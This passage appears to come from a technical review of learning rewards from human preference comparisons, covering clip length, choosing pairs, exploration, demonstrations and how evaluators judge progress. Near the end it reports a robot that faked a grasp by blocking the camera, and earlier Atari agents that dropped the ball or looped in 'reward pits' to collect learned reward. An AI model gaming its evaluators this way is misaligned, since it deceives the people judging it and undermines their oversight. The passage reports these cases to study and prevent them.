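An experiment that fixes the number of labels instead of the viewing time can easily overstate the benefit of longer clips. *LEMUR* (2026) compares clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps at 300 labels per evaluator and reports better results with longer clips. The paper suggests that longer clips may provide more context, but the longest clips also contained 50 times as much footage as the shortest.

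People may also become less reliable as clips get longer. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators independently looked for failures in each of 914 robot videos. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), fell from 0.77 for videos of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for videos longer than 80 seconds. Finding failures is a different task from comparing two clips, and even the shortest group includes videos much longer than those in the Atari studies. Still, this suggests the error rate in the 17-second example might not stay at 5%.

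### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

Researchers can choose which clips to pair instead of changing the clips. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This method made results worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random selection.

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Suppose the models' estimates of the difference between two clips vary by 1 in either direction. If the true difference is 0, the predicted probability that the first clip wins ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, but if the true difference is 4, only from 0.95 to 0.99. The models therefore disagree most when the clips are about equally good, which is also when people find them hardest to compare. When the team labelled 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips at each of several reward differences,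 their labels matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank.

The S-EPOA method first trains the agent without any reward to perform a range of clearly different behaviours, or skills. It then favours pairs of clips from skills with very different estimated rewards, while also taking disagreement into account. Its developers tested it on four walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks: opening a door, pressing a button and opening a window. A program supplied the labels and answered at random whenever two attempts had similar total rewards. S-EPOA outperformed earlier methods on most of the walking and running tasks.

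This test somewhat favours S-EPOA, because the program made mistakes on exactly the kind of pairs that the method avoids. But S-EPOA also learned faster on a four-legged running task when the program made no mistakes, so fewer errors cannot be its only benefit.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to recorded behaviour, where the agent cannot produce new clips. It predicts which new pairs will be clear by learning from pairs that the evaluator skipped as too similar. The table gives the share of chosen pairs that a simulated evaluator could tell apart. The two methods used different rules for what counts as distinguishable, so figures are comparable only within a row.

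| Task | Method | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged cheetah, running | *S-EPOA* | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | *S-EPOA* | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | *S-EPOA* | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | *S-EPOA* | 25% | 29% |
| Turning a dial | *CLARIFY* | 32% | 76% |
| Using a hammer | *CLARIFY* | 13% | 63% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | *CLARIFY* | 26% | 69% |
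| Two-legged walker, walking | *CLARIFY* | 16% | 47% |

CLARIFY also tested the walker with human labellers, who gave 100 answers in each of three runs. When CLARIFY's method replaced selection by disagreement, the share of pairs the labellers could judge rose from 53% to 63%, and their accuracy on those pairs rose from 67% to 87%. The agent's score rose from 266 to 421, still well below the 830 scored by an agent trained on the true reward.

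Choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear can lower success. In *CLARIFY*, it reduced success from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. The paper suggests that the chosen pairs may have been too similar to one another. *SENIOR* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which favours clips with a lot of movement in distinct directions. These clips are easier to compare, but the rule could miss important moments in tasks where the robot has to hold still.

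Another approach is to make the agent's behaviour more varied. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) asked five people to compare 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot. For each pair, participants chose the robot whose posture was closer to that in a reference video, or answered "can't decide". When the two robots were about equally far from the reference, participants answered "can't decide" for around 60% of pairs. When the difference in distance was above a certain level, they always chose. Their choices were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, which suggests that letting people decline to answer prevents many errors.

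DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compares clips from different policies. It also rewards the new policy for behavior that people could tell apart from that of earlier policies. With simulated labels and the strictest threshold for telling clips apart, removing this reward more than tripled the number of comparisons needed. Methods that compared clips from a single policy did not learn the target posture within 2,000 comparisons.

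Most tasks in these studies give some reward for partial success, so clips differ in quality even early in training. Montezuma's Revenge is harder because the recordings may contain almost no rewarded clips.

### What to measure in a first batch

Developers can detect these problems before training the agent on a learned reward by having two people independently label the same pairs of clips, then counting ties, "can't tell" answers and disagreements. Both Atari teams began with 500 pairs from the agent's initial behaviour. At 750 labels an hour, a second person could label those pairs in about 40 minutes.

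The share of pairs with a clear winner should be well above the error rate. If only 2% of pairs have a clear winner and people mislabel 5%, most of the apparent preferences may be mistakes. In a batch of 500 pairs, a 2% share means about 10 pairs with a clear winner, though chance could easily make the count 4 or 16. A batch of that size therefore gives a rough estimate, but one precise enough to distinguish 2% from 20%.

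Developers should calculate agreement separately for pairs on which both people picked a winner, because when nearly every pair is a tie, two people can agree on 98% of pairs without providing any useful preferences. On pairs with a winner, two people who make mistakes independently will agree about 90% of the time if each errs on 5% of pairs, and 82% of the time if each errs on 10%. Counting the pairs that only one person calls a tie would also help test the worked example's assumption that mistakes fall on ties.

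If the tie rate is high, the next step is to repeat the test with longer clips. A sharp drop in ties means the original clips were too short to include the rewards. If even clips of whole attempts nearly always tie, the agent is probably not reaching anything worth preferring, and a better choice of pairs won't fix that.

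## What if the agent never reaches the goal by itself?

People can only compare behaviour that the agent produces. If the agent sometimes reaches a reward, people will eventually see it by labelling more clips or longer ones. If the agent never reaches it, no clip contains the reward, and the reward model cannot learn the reward's value even from perfect labels. Rare rewards and hard exploration often occur together, as in Montezuma's Revenge, but they are separate problems, since Hero has dense rewards and is still hard to explore.

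### How poor coverage sustains itself

Ibarz and colleagues name two main problems with learning from preferences alone. One is poor coverage, which means the agent's behaviour includes too narrow a range of situations. In Montezuma's Revenge, an untrained agent moves around part of the first room and usually dies before it gets the key, so all the early clips come from that area. Most pairs tie, and when a person does prefer one clip, the difference is usually minor.

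These labels contain no information about keys or doors, so the reward model's predictions about them are little more than guesses. The agent trains on those predictions, which don't reliably reward it for moving toward the key. Its next clips come from the same area, so the new labels are just as uninformative.

People can break this circle if they can see partial progress. For example, they might prefer a clip in which the character is closer to the key, and the agent could then move outward a little at a time. The human labellers in the Atari study favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, but the agent ended up trapped in repetitive behaviour.

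Coverage can also be too narrow when the agent is making progress. *PB²* (2025) illustrates this with an agent that must reach the top right corner of a flat area. The current reward model assigns higher reward to the whole upper region, so a single agent's paths cluster there and give people few useful contrasts. PB² trains several agents and rewards them for behaving differently, which spreads out the paths. *SENIOR* uses one agent and gives it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations that the labels suggest people would prefer. Both methods widen the search, but people still need to see some difference that makes them prefer one behaviour to another.

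### What demonstrations change

Demonstrations supply clips of places that the agent cannot yet reach. In the Atari study, the agent first learned to copy the expert, so its early clips showed some of the expert's behavior. It also kept the expert's recordings in memory throughout training. An extra term in the training loss pushed the estimated value of each expert action above the values of the other actions by a fixed margin.

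Scores improved significantly with only 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single recording, and half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them. This is likely because a single recording shows a complete route, and further recordings mostly repeat it. The five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge total about 20 minutes of play, or about four minutes each, while labelling 6,800 pairs takes about nine hours.

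The automatic labels, which mark clips from demonstrations as better than clips of early play, raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in most other games. Every automatic label marks one clip as better, whereas in the earlier example of a game with rare rewards, only about 135 of 6,800 pairs were informative. The automatic labels can also favour an expert's clip that contains no reward, which makes places along the expert's route attractive to the agent.

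The agent still depended on the expert after this start. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the term that favours expert actions, scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They also found by accident that covering the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play reduced scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

With demonstrations, the agent still scored far below the expert. In Montezuma's Revenge, even the agent trained on the true reward reached only about a seventh of the expert's average score, so most of the gap has little to do with the labels.

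A weak expert can hold the agent back. In Enduro, where the trained agents outscored the expert, more labels improved the score only when the agent had no demonstrations, because the pull towards the expert's actions worked against the feedback. Gradually removing that pull raised the score. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled the ball behind the bricks, and automatic labels that favoured the expert's clips lowered the score. But a weak expert did no harm in Pong, where the expert usually lost and the agent scored 19 with or without demonstrations.

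### Letting people choose where to explore

People can only demonstrate tasks they can do, but a person who can't steer a robot arm may still be able to tell which of two positions is closer to the goal. The HuGE (Human Guided Exploration) method in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) uses such judgments to influence where the agent explores, but not to define its reward.

A person sees two situations that the agent has already reached, along with the goal, and picks the closer one. A neural network called the goal selector learns from these answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, to estimate each situation's distance d from the goal. The system then chooses a situation for the agent to return to, with a probability proportional to

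exp(−α d)

where α sets how much the system trusts the estimate. If one situation is closer than another by 1 unit, it is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen when α is 1, and about 148 times as likely when α is 5. The agent travels to the chosen situation and acts at random from there, which may take it somewhere new.

The policy learns from these journeys in hindsight, by treating whatever situation the agent reached as a goal and learning to repeat the actions that led there. A person's wrong answer can send the agent exploring in the wrong direction, but the policy still learns correctly how to reach the places the agent visited. In ordinary reward learning, a wrong answer can change what the agent is trying to achieve.

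The team tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, and it solved all six. A program computed the labels from a hand-written distance formula. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over four runs. Each task has its own units, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | HuGE | Hindsight learning alone | Learned reward | Distance formula as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms: cross four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
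| Maze: find the exit of a large maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pusher: push a puck around two walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen: open two cabinets and a microwave in order | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking: stack three blocks in order | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Bandu: build a small castle from four pieces | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

The learned-reward agent used the 2017 method with the same kind of comparisons. It did not complete Four Rooms, Maze or Pusher, although it got much closer than the other methods that failed. It made almost no progress in block stacking or Bandu, and its results in the kitchen varied widely between runs.

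The last column helps separate the causes. In block stacking and Bandu, an agent trained directly on the distance formula also failed, so the labels were probably not the main obstacle. In Four Rooms and Maze, that agent reached the goal and the learned-reward agent didn't, which suggests the learned reward was the problem. But the learned-reward agent also had a smaller policy network, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

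Hindsight learning alone failed on all six tasks, but it lacked both human guidance and the step of returning to an earlier situation to explore from there. Only the Four Rooms experiment tested returning without guidance, by sending the agent back to rarely visited situations. The agent's final distance from the goal was 0.13, compared with 1.15 for hindsight learning alone. Much of HuGE's advantage in that task therefore seems to come from returning and exploring, while guidance keeps the agent from searching rooms that don't lead to the goal.

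Further tests in Four Rooms support the claim that HuGE tolerates poor feedback. Adding noise to the labels slowed learning but did not prevent success. The agent also learned more slowly but still succeeded when it received labels only for pairs whose distances from the goal differed by about one room or more. Five labels per round worked about as well as 100, but one label per round was clearly worse.

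For the kitchen task, the team also collected 2,678 labels from 109 volunteers in 13 countries, all acquaintances of the project's collaborators. Each volunteer gave about 25 labels, which took less than two minutes. The agent learned better from these labels than from the program's. The team suggests that people may have supplied more information than the simple formula did. The crowd's labels also gave better results than 1,670 labels from four people in a repeat of the experiment. The team takes this to suggest that more varied feedback does no harm, although the crowd also supplied more labels.

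HuGE needs a goal that someone can specify as a state, such as a finished stack of blocks. A robot's backflip has no such final state, because the robot starts and ends on its feet. A helpful answer doesn't have one either, because many different texts could be equally helpful. Hindsight learning also teaches the agent only to reach a state, regardless of whether it moves safely or gracefully on the way.

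*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LOPE, a method that guides the agent without a reward model or a single goal state. LOPE keeps the eight most preferred recordings and pushes the policy to visit similar situations. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk and then find its way through a maze. LOPE learned to reach the target, while PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward from comparisons of clips, never received a positive reward.

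This comparison has two important limitations. First, LOPE's agent also received the true reward whenever it reached the target. Second, the preferences followed fixed rules that favoured recordings passing waypoints further along the route, so they contained part of the solution. A separate test in a grid world, where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and find treasure, partly addresses the first limitation. Without the preference guidance, the agent never found the treasure. When the team instead removed the training step that used the true reward, the agent found it but learned slowly.

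### Theory of exploration from preferences

Theorists study which pairs a system should show people so that it finds good behaviour quickly. Many algorithms use optimism, which means they judge an uncertain option by how good it could plausibly be. The system tries an option that might be very good, and either benefits from it or learns that it is worse than estimated. This works well with ratings because each trial reduces the uncertainty about the option tried, but a comparison reduces only the uncertainty about the difference between two options.

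*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question, with rewards of 10, 8 and 0. A fixed reference policy, usually the model before RLHF, nearly always gives the worst answer. In each round, the system compares an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The two good answers beat the bad one with probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.9997, so the labels barely distinguish the good answers from each other. A direct comparison between them would favour the better one with probability 0.88, and a few dozen such labels would be enough to identify it.

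Their lower bound makes this precise. Let κ measure how rarely the reference policy gives a good answer, so that each of the two good answers has probability 1/κ. Let r be the highest reward. With probability at least 1/64, the policy stays at least 0.01 below the best achievable value for

min(κ, exp(r) / 2)

rounds. If r is 10 and κ is 10,000, that is 10,000 rounds. The guaranteed loss and its probability are both small, so the result shows that this kind of algorithm can waste a very long time, not that it usually will.

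Comparing two answers from the current policy has a different weakness. In another three-answer example, the system can keep comparing two bad answers because its estimates of how they differ from a third, better answer are uncertain, and it rarely tries that third answer. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the newest policy with one from the policy before it. The earlier policy then improves along with the newest one, so the labels stay informative. Their guarantee no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards, but the proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and covers only a fixed list of answers with no varying prompts. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another way to avoid the exponential growth, by measuring the policy's shortfall in preferences instead of rewards.

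For tasks with many steps, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines random exploration with a statistical method for choosing the most informative pairs of whole attempts. The agent provably approaches the best policy if it has a reliable procedure for learning from whatever reward it currently estimates. That condition is hard to meet in Montezuma's Revenge, where standard agents fail even with the true reward.

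### Why pretrained models have a head start

A pretrained language model does not begin with random text. It already produces answers of varying quality, so people have something to compare from the start. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this head start with the coverage coefficient,

C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

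where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π* is the best policy that training could reach under a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The maximum is over all prompts and answers. Roughly, C is the number of answers that the starting model must produce before a good one appears by chance. If the best policy always gives one particular answer and the starting model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000.

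Foster and colleagues prove that learning with little computation requires good coverage, although learning from few labels does not. In their worst case, a single hidden answer earns a high reward, and an algorithm must either draw about C answers from the starting model or search an enormous space of possible models. Carefully choosing which answers people judge can reduce the number of labels, but it doesn't remove the computation needed to produce a good answer. The proof covers a simplified class of models, similar to a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

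Robot policies can have the same advantage. In *SmoothRL* (2026), a pretrained policy put the cap on a pen in only 8% of attempts, mostly because it made similar movements wherever the cap was. At that rate, 50 attempts contain four successes on average, which training can reinforce. The success rate rose to 67% in the first phase of reinforcement learning. *RL Token* (2026) started from a policy that already succeeded often at a task of several hundred steps with a sparse reward. Training kept the success rate high and halved the number of steps, while two other reinforcement learning methods failed to learn the task effectively. Without the pretrained policy's suggested action as an input, the agent's early exploration drifted and it learned more slowly.

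The head start disappears when a task requires something the starting model almost never does. *POPE* (2026) gave a language model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in a mathematics training set. The model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. A program checks the answers, so the reward is accurate, but the model gets no signal to learn from on problems it never solves.

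Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this barrier with a puzzle whose difficulty they could control. A small language model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one branch. With three branches of three points each, the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, and all four reinforcement learning methods solved the task. With ten branches of ten points each, the model never found a correct path under any of the four methods. Some of the methods were designed to reward intermediate steps or encourage varied answers, but the intermediate rewards also depended on some attempts succeeding.

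Adding an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five points, allowed the model to learn the hard puzzle without any change to the algorithm. The easier puzzles had to require the right skill. When they had only two branches, the model learned to check two and then give up, and when the branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. However, POPE reports that mixing easy and hard mathematics problems mainly sped up progress on the easy ones and often stalled progress on the hard ones, so easier tasks are not a dependable substitute for demonstrations. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the language-model equivalent of demonstrations, training the model on expert solutions combined with its own reasoning before reinforcement learning begins.

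### How often does the starting policy succeed?

Developers can test for this problem before collecting any preference labels by running the starting policy on complete attempts and counting the successes. A person can count them if no program can. If all n attempts fail, developers can rule out a success rate above roughly 3/n with about 95% confidence. For example, 300 failures in a row suggest a rate below 1%, though they don't prove that success is impossible.

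*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) applies a similar test to language models, counting a problem as hard if 64 attempts produce no correct answer. Reinforcement learning directly on these problems brought little or no improvement. The cutoff is somewhat rough for individual problems, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts slightly more than half the time.

If the task has several stages, it helps to count how many attempts complete each one. A kitchen robot that often opens the first cabinet but never reaches the microwave needs help with the second stage, and a demonstration of that stage may be enough.

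An agent that never succeeds at the start may still improve through training. Where a true reward exists, developers can check for this by training the same agent on that reward instead of preference labels. If the agent still never succeeds, better labels alone are unlikely to help, and the task needs demonstrations, suitable easier versions or guided exploration. If it does succeed, learning from labels may still fail, because the true reward registers every success, while labels in the largest Atari schedule covered at most 0.68% of the agent's steps. If the agent reached a goal 100 times during training and the labelled clips were spread evenly, people would see it less than once on average.

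## What if apparent progress leads away from the goal?

When an agent never reaches its goal, people can still help it by preferring clips in which it seems to get closer. This works only if the situations they prefer lead to the goal. Apparent progress is misleading when a situation looks closer to the goal but the goal is harder to reach from there.

### A maze with a dead end beside the exit

For example, a maze might have two rows of five cells. The agent starts at the left end of the bottom row, and the exit is at the right end of the same row. One wall blocks the bottom row just before the exit, and another separates the two rows everywhere except at their ends. To get out, the agent must go up, walk right along the top row and come down, which takes six moves. If it heads straight for the exit, it reaches a dead end after three moves.

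Suppose an evaluator compares pairs of positions and prefers the one that looks closer to the exit, ignoring the walls. The reward model then learns a score that rises as this distance falls, such as 5 minus the distance.

| Position | Distance ignoring walls | Moves to the exit | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Dead end | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Top row, left end | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Top row, middle | 3 | 3 | 2 |
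| Top row, right end | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Exit | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The dead end is a local maximum, so the reward falls as soon as the agent leaves. The agent earns 4 points per step by standing there. To reach the exit, it has to walk back through rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 before they rise again. It earns 16 fewer points on this detour than it would by standing still, and the exit gives only 1 point more per step than the dead end. Leaving therefore earns more in total only if the agent can stay at the exit for more than 16 steps, which is impossible if the attempt ends there.

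An agent that learns by trial and error also has to find the exit first. From the dead end, random choices among four directions produce the nine correct moves in a row about once in 262,000 attempts. More labels from the same evaluator would not help, because this evaluator marks down the first move of the correct route, which takes the agent from distance 4 to distance 5. An evaluator who counted the moves to the exit would produce a reward that leads the agent out, so whether apparent progress misleads depends on how the evaluator judges it as well as on the maze.

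Torne and colleagues tested HuGE, a method that uses people's judgments of closeness to the goal only to choose where to explore. In their Four Rooms task, the agent starts in the room next to the goal but has to go through the other two rooms to get there. When they added large errors to the labels, the score learned from them had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. HuGE still worked, but they argue that an agent using the score as its reward could settle on a wrong peak.

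The extra peaks came from noise, so they are evidence that wrong judgments can create local maxima, but not that dead ends can. The walls in Four Rooms are closer to the maze example. The correct score changes abruptly across them, and the team added a special input layer to help the network fit such jumps. A network that smoothed over a jump would score both sides of the wall similarly and could draw an agent towards the wrong side.

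### When encouragement backfired

Rewarding intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and human labellers often do it without being asked. The Atari labellers, for example, preferred clips that seemed to show exploration, which created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits". The agent probably got stuck in them because the reward model's input was only the last few screen images. If images of a character walking left score well, the agent can keep earning reward by walking left, returning and walking left again, without exploring anything new.

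In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent became passive because the labellers disliked deaths. The way to the key leads past dangers, so moving towards it risks a penalty that the agent can avoid by doing nothing.

In Pong and Breakout, people prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Short clips may encourage this, since 1.7 seconds of Pong can show a hit without showing who wins the point. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Breakout also listed hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks.

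In Pong, more human labels seem to have partly fixed the problem. A few synthetic labels were enough to solve the game, while the score with human labels improved significantly as people supplied more. This is uncertain, though, because there was only one run for each number of human labels.

### When encouragement helped

In Enduro, credit for attempts at overtaking probably helped because random driving, which seldom passes another car, can still catch up with one.

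The instructions for the Ant task, which uses a simulated four-legged robot, ranked standing upright first. If neither robot was upright, people were to prefer the one whose body was higher, and if both were, the one moving faster to the right. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that simple bonus helped less than the human labels did. For Hopper and Walker, two other simulated robots, the instructions ranked forward movement first and used height only to break ties. Human labels did not outperform synthetic ones on those tasks, but the robots differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of the order.

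Ibarz and colleagues think reward shaping probably also explains why human labels worked better than synthetic ones in Beamrider, but they do not say which behaviour people encouraged.

### What separates the two groups?

Encouragement may help when the encouraged state reliably precedes success. A car has to catch up before it can overtake, and a robot has to be upright to walk well. But in Montezuma's Revenge, walking in one direction often doesn't bring the player closer to the goal.

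Pong is a counterexample to the simplest version of this answer. Players win points by hitting the ball, so a hit comes before almost every success, but it also comes before many failures. A more useful measure is how often success follows the encouraged state. By this measure, staying alive in Montezuma's Revenge is also a poor state to encourage, because the agent can stay alive indefinitely without getting the key.

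But an upright robot can stand still forever too, so it also matters whether people prefer the goal to a step towards it. In the Ant task, when both robots were upright, the faster one was preferred. In Enduro, the agent could have stayed alongside other cars without passing them, as Christiano and colleagues deliberately taught an agent to do in a separate experiment with about 1,300 comparisons. But labellers who want the agent to overtake would presumably prefer a completed pass to an attempt. In Pong, however, labellers ranked hitting the ball above winning the point that the hit was supposed to lead to.

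The agent can also undo its progress and collect the same reward again, as it did by dropping the ball. Rewarding changes in progress avoids this. In the maze, the agent would get 3 in total for walking into the dead end, lose 3 for returning to the start and gain 4 for going from there to the exit. The rewards around any loop would add up to zero. The agent might still get stuck in the dead end at first, but it would get no further reward for staying there.

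Beamrider is harder to classify. The 2017 instructions described getting shot as "very bad". If the later labellers judged the same way, they punished deaths as people did in Montezuma's Revenge, but with the opposite result. Perhaps avoiding danger helped because a ship that survives can keep shooting. These six cases are too few to confirm the explanation, especially since it was devised after the results were known, but developers can test its predictions on a new task.

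### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

Whether labels warn the agent about a dead end depends on what people compare. The usual method assumes that they compare partial return, the total reward collected within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a predictable result, the formula is

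regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward that the agent could still collect from a given state. Suppose that the true reward in the maze is −1 per move until the agent gets out. V is then −6 at the start, −9 in the dead end and −3 in the middle of the top row.

In clip A, the agent walks three cells right into the dead end. In clip B, it goes up and then two cells right. Both clips have a partial return of −3, but their regrets differ:

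regret(A) = −6 − (−3 − 9) = 6

regret(B) = −6 − (−3 − 3) = 0

An evaluator who compares partial return sees no difference between the clips. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one who compares regret prefers B with a probability above 0.99. One who compares only each clip's final distance from the exit prefers A, because A ends one cell away and B ends three.

Partial return can even favour the worse clip. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the first clip ends before the crash, so the car heading for the wall has the higher partial return.

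The regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it, but Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of people with less expertise. An evaluator who overlooks the wall in the maze will misjudge the dead end even when trying to judge decisions. The 2017 instruction to judge only visible events pushes people towards partial return. It may discourage speculation about what looks promising, but following it also means ignoring a dead end whose bad consequences come after the clip.

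*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people do compare regret, the usual method produces a reward model that approximates the negative regret of each move rather than its reward. In the maze, every correct move would score 0, each move into the dead end −2, and standing still −1. Moves back out of the dead end would also score 0, because they are the best moves available there. The dead end would no longer be a trap, and the agent could choose well by looking only one move ahead.

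They prove that using the exact values as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. This may help explain why the usual method often works even though it describes human preferences poorly. But a learned version contains errors, which can matter when the agent can move in a loop. If stepping from one cell to the next and stepping back each wrongly scored +0.1, the agent would gain 0.2 per round trip and could go back and forth forever, which would look much like a reward pit.

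### What people compare in experiments

Knox and colleagues tested the two models in 2022 with a simple delivery game. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same game to test whether people can learn to follow a particular preference model. The player drives a vehicle across a grid, gaining 50 points for reaching the destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move loses 1 or 2 points, and a coin adds 1.

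In the main experiment, one group of ten people learned to compare clips by partial return, called the "score so far". A second group of ten learned to compare them by the "biggest possible final score", which is equivalent to comparing regret when both clips begin in the same place. Both groups practised on other maps and received feedback. A third group of ten learned the game but no rule for comparing clips. Each person then labelled 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

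The team also tried showing the relevant numbers beside the clips, training people in one game before they labelled another, and changing only the question. The table gives the share of labels that matched each model, first without and then with the intervention.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
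| Training in one game, labelling another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's labels matched regret more often than partial return in all four experiments. On a seven-point scale, people who had learned the regret rule rated their agreement with it 6.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those who had learned the partial return rule. But everyone knew the game's scoring and could see the map. Someone judging a short video of an unfamiliar robot has much less information, so these experiments probably overstate how well people notice dead ends in practice.

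Training people to judge by regret did not carry over to a second game. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people in that group found it harder to concentrate. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move people towards regret either, but asking about "immediate outcomes" did move them towards partial return.

A weakness of the main experiment is that its groups may have differed in more than their training. The team replaced participants who failed its checks of understanding and attention, removing 9 of 19 people from the untrained group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

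Closer agreement with a model did not always produce a better reward either. When the system assumed regret, labels from people trained on regret led to near-optimal policies more often than labels from untrained people, but labels from people trained on partial return gave poor results when the system assumed partial return. The team attributes the poor results partly to the choice of clips. If two clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so comparing the clips cannot determine the constant. But the constant affects whether the agent should finish quickly or keep collecting rewards, as in the maze. Results improved when the team added 50 synthetic labels for pairs in which one clip reached the destination early.

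### Do better ratings predict success?

Developers can test for misleading progress before training an agent on a learned reward. They run the starting policy through many complete attempts and save one moment from each, always after the same number of steps. People then compare these moments without seeing how the attempts ended, and developers check whether the attempts with better-rated moments succeeded more often.

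Suppose 40 of 200 attempts succeed. If the better-rated half contains 30 of those successes and the other half contains 10, the ratings are useful. If the numbers are reversed, apparent progress is misleading, and a difference of that size would rarely arise by chance. If each half contains about 20, the ratings do little to predict success at that stage. Choosing moments from the same step matters, since later moments may both look better and be closer to success simply because more time has passed. Repeating the test at several stages is also useful because a dead end may look promising only near the end of a task.

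Whether an agent succeeds from a given state depends on its policy, because a clumsy agent can fail from a good position. If the agent never succeeds, developers can restart a simulator from highly and poorly rated states and see whether a more capable policy or a person succeeds from them. Where restarting is impossible, people can compare moments from a demonstration with moments from the agent's failures. If they rate a dead end above most of the demonstrated route, training on their labels is likely to lead the agent to that dead end.

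Pong needs one more check because an agent can reach a useful state without going on to succeed. Developers can include some pairs of clips in which one shows the encouraged behaviour and the other shows success. If people often prefer the encouraged behaviour, their instructions need changing before training begins. Automatic progress scores for robots need similar tests because they can keep rising while an attempt fails.

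## What if success and failure look alike on camera?

An agent can fall just short of the goal without the evaluator noticing. In an early test of learning from comparisons, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. Adding thick white lines to the scene made depth easier to judge and solved the problem.

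More labels from the same view would probably not have helped. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but a misleading camera angle biases all the labelers towards the same wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score a hand in front of the object as highly as a grasp, and the agent learns to do whichever is easier.

The fake grasp is a near miss, a failed attempt that looks like a success. An evaluator or reward model that accepts it as a success makes a false positive error. Near misses are possible in many robot tasks, because success can depend on details such as whether a peg is fully seated or whether a lid touches a bowl on its way to the table.

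### Where reward models disagree with people

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three reward models with human judgments of real robot videos. The videos come from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at several sites choose a task, run different policies on the same robot from similar starting positions, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. For pairs of attempts with different human scores, the paper checks whether the reward model gave a higher total to the attempt the person scored higher, which guessing would get right half the time.

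The first reward model, ReWind, learned from successful demonstrations and from altered copies of them that served as examples of failure. GVL uses GPT-5, a vision-language model (one that processes images as well as text), to score the frames of a video. Dopamine is a vision-language model with extra training on progress labels.

The tasks fell into seven types. On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

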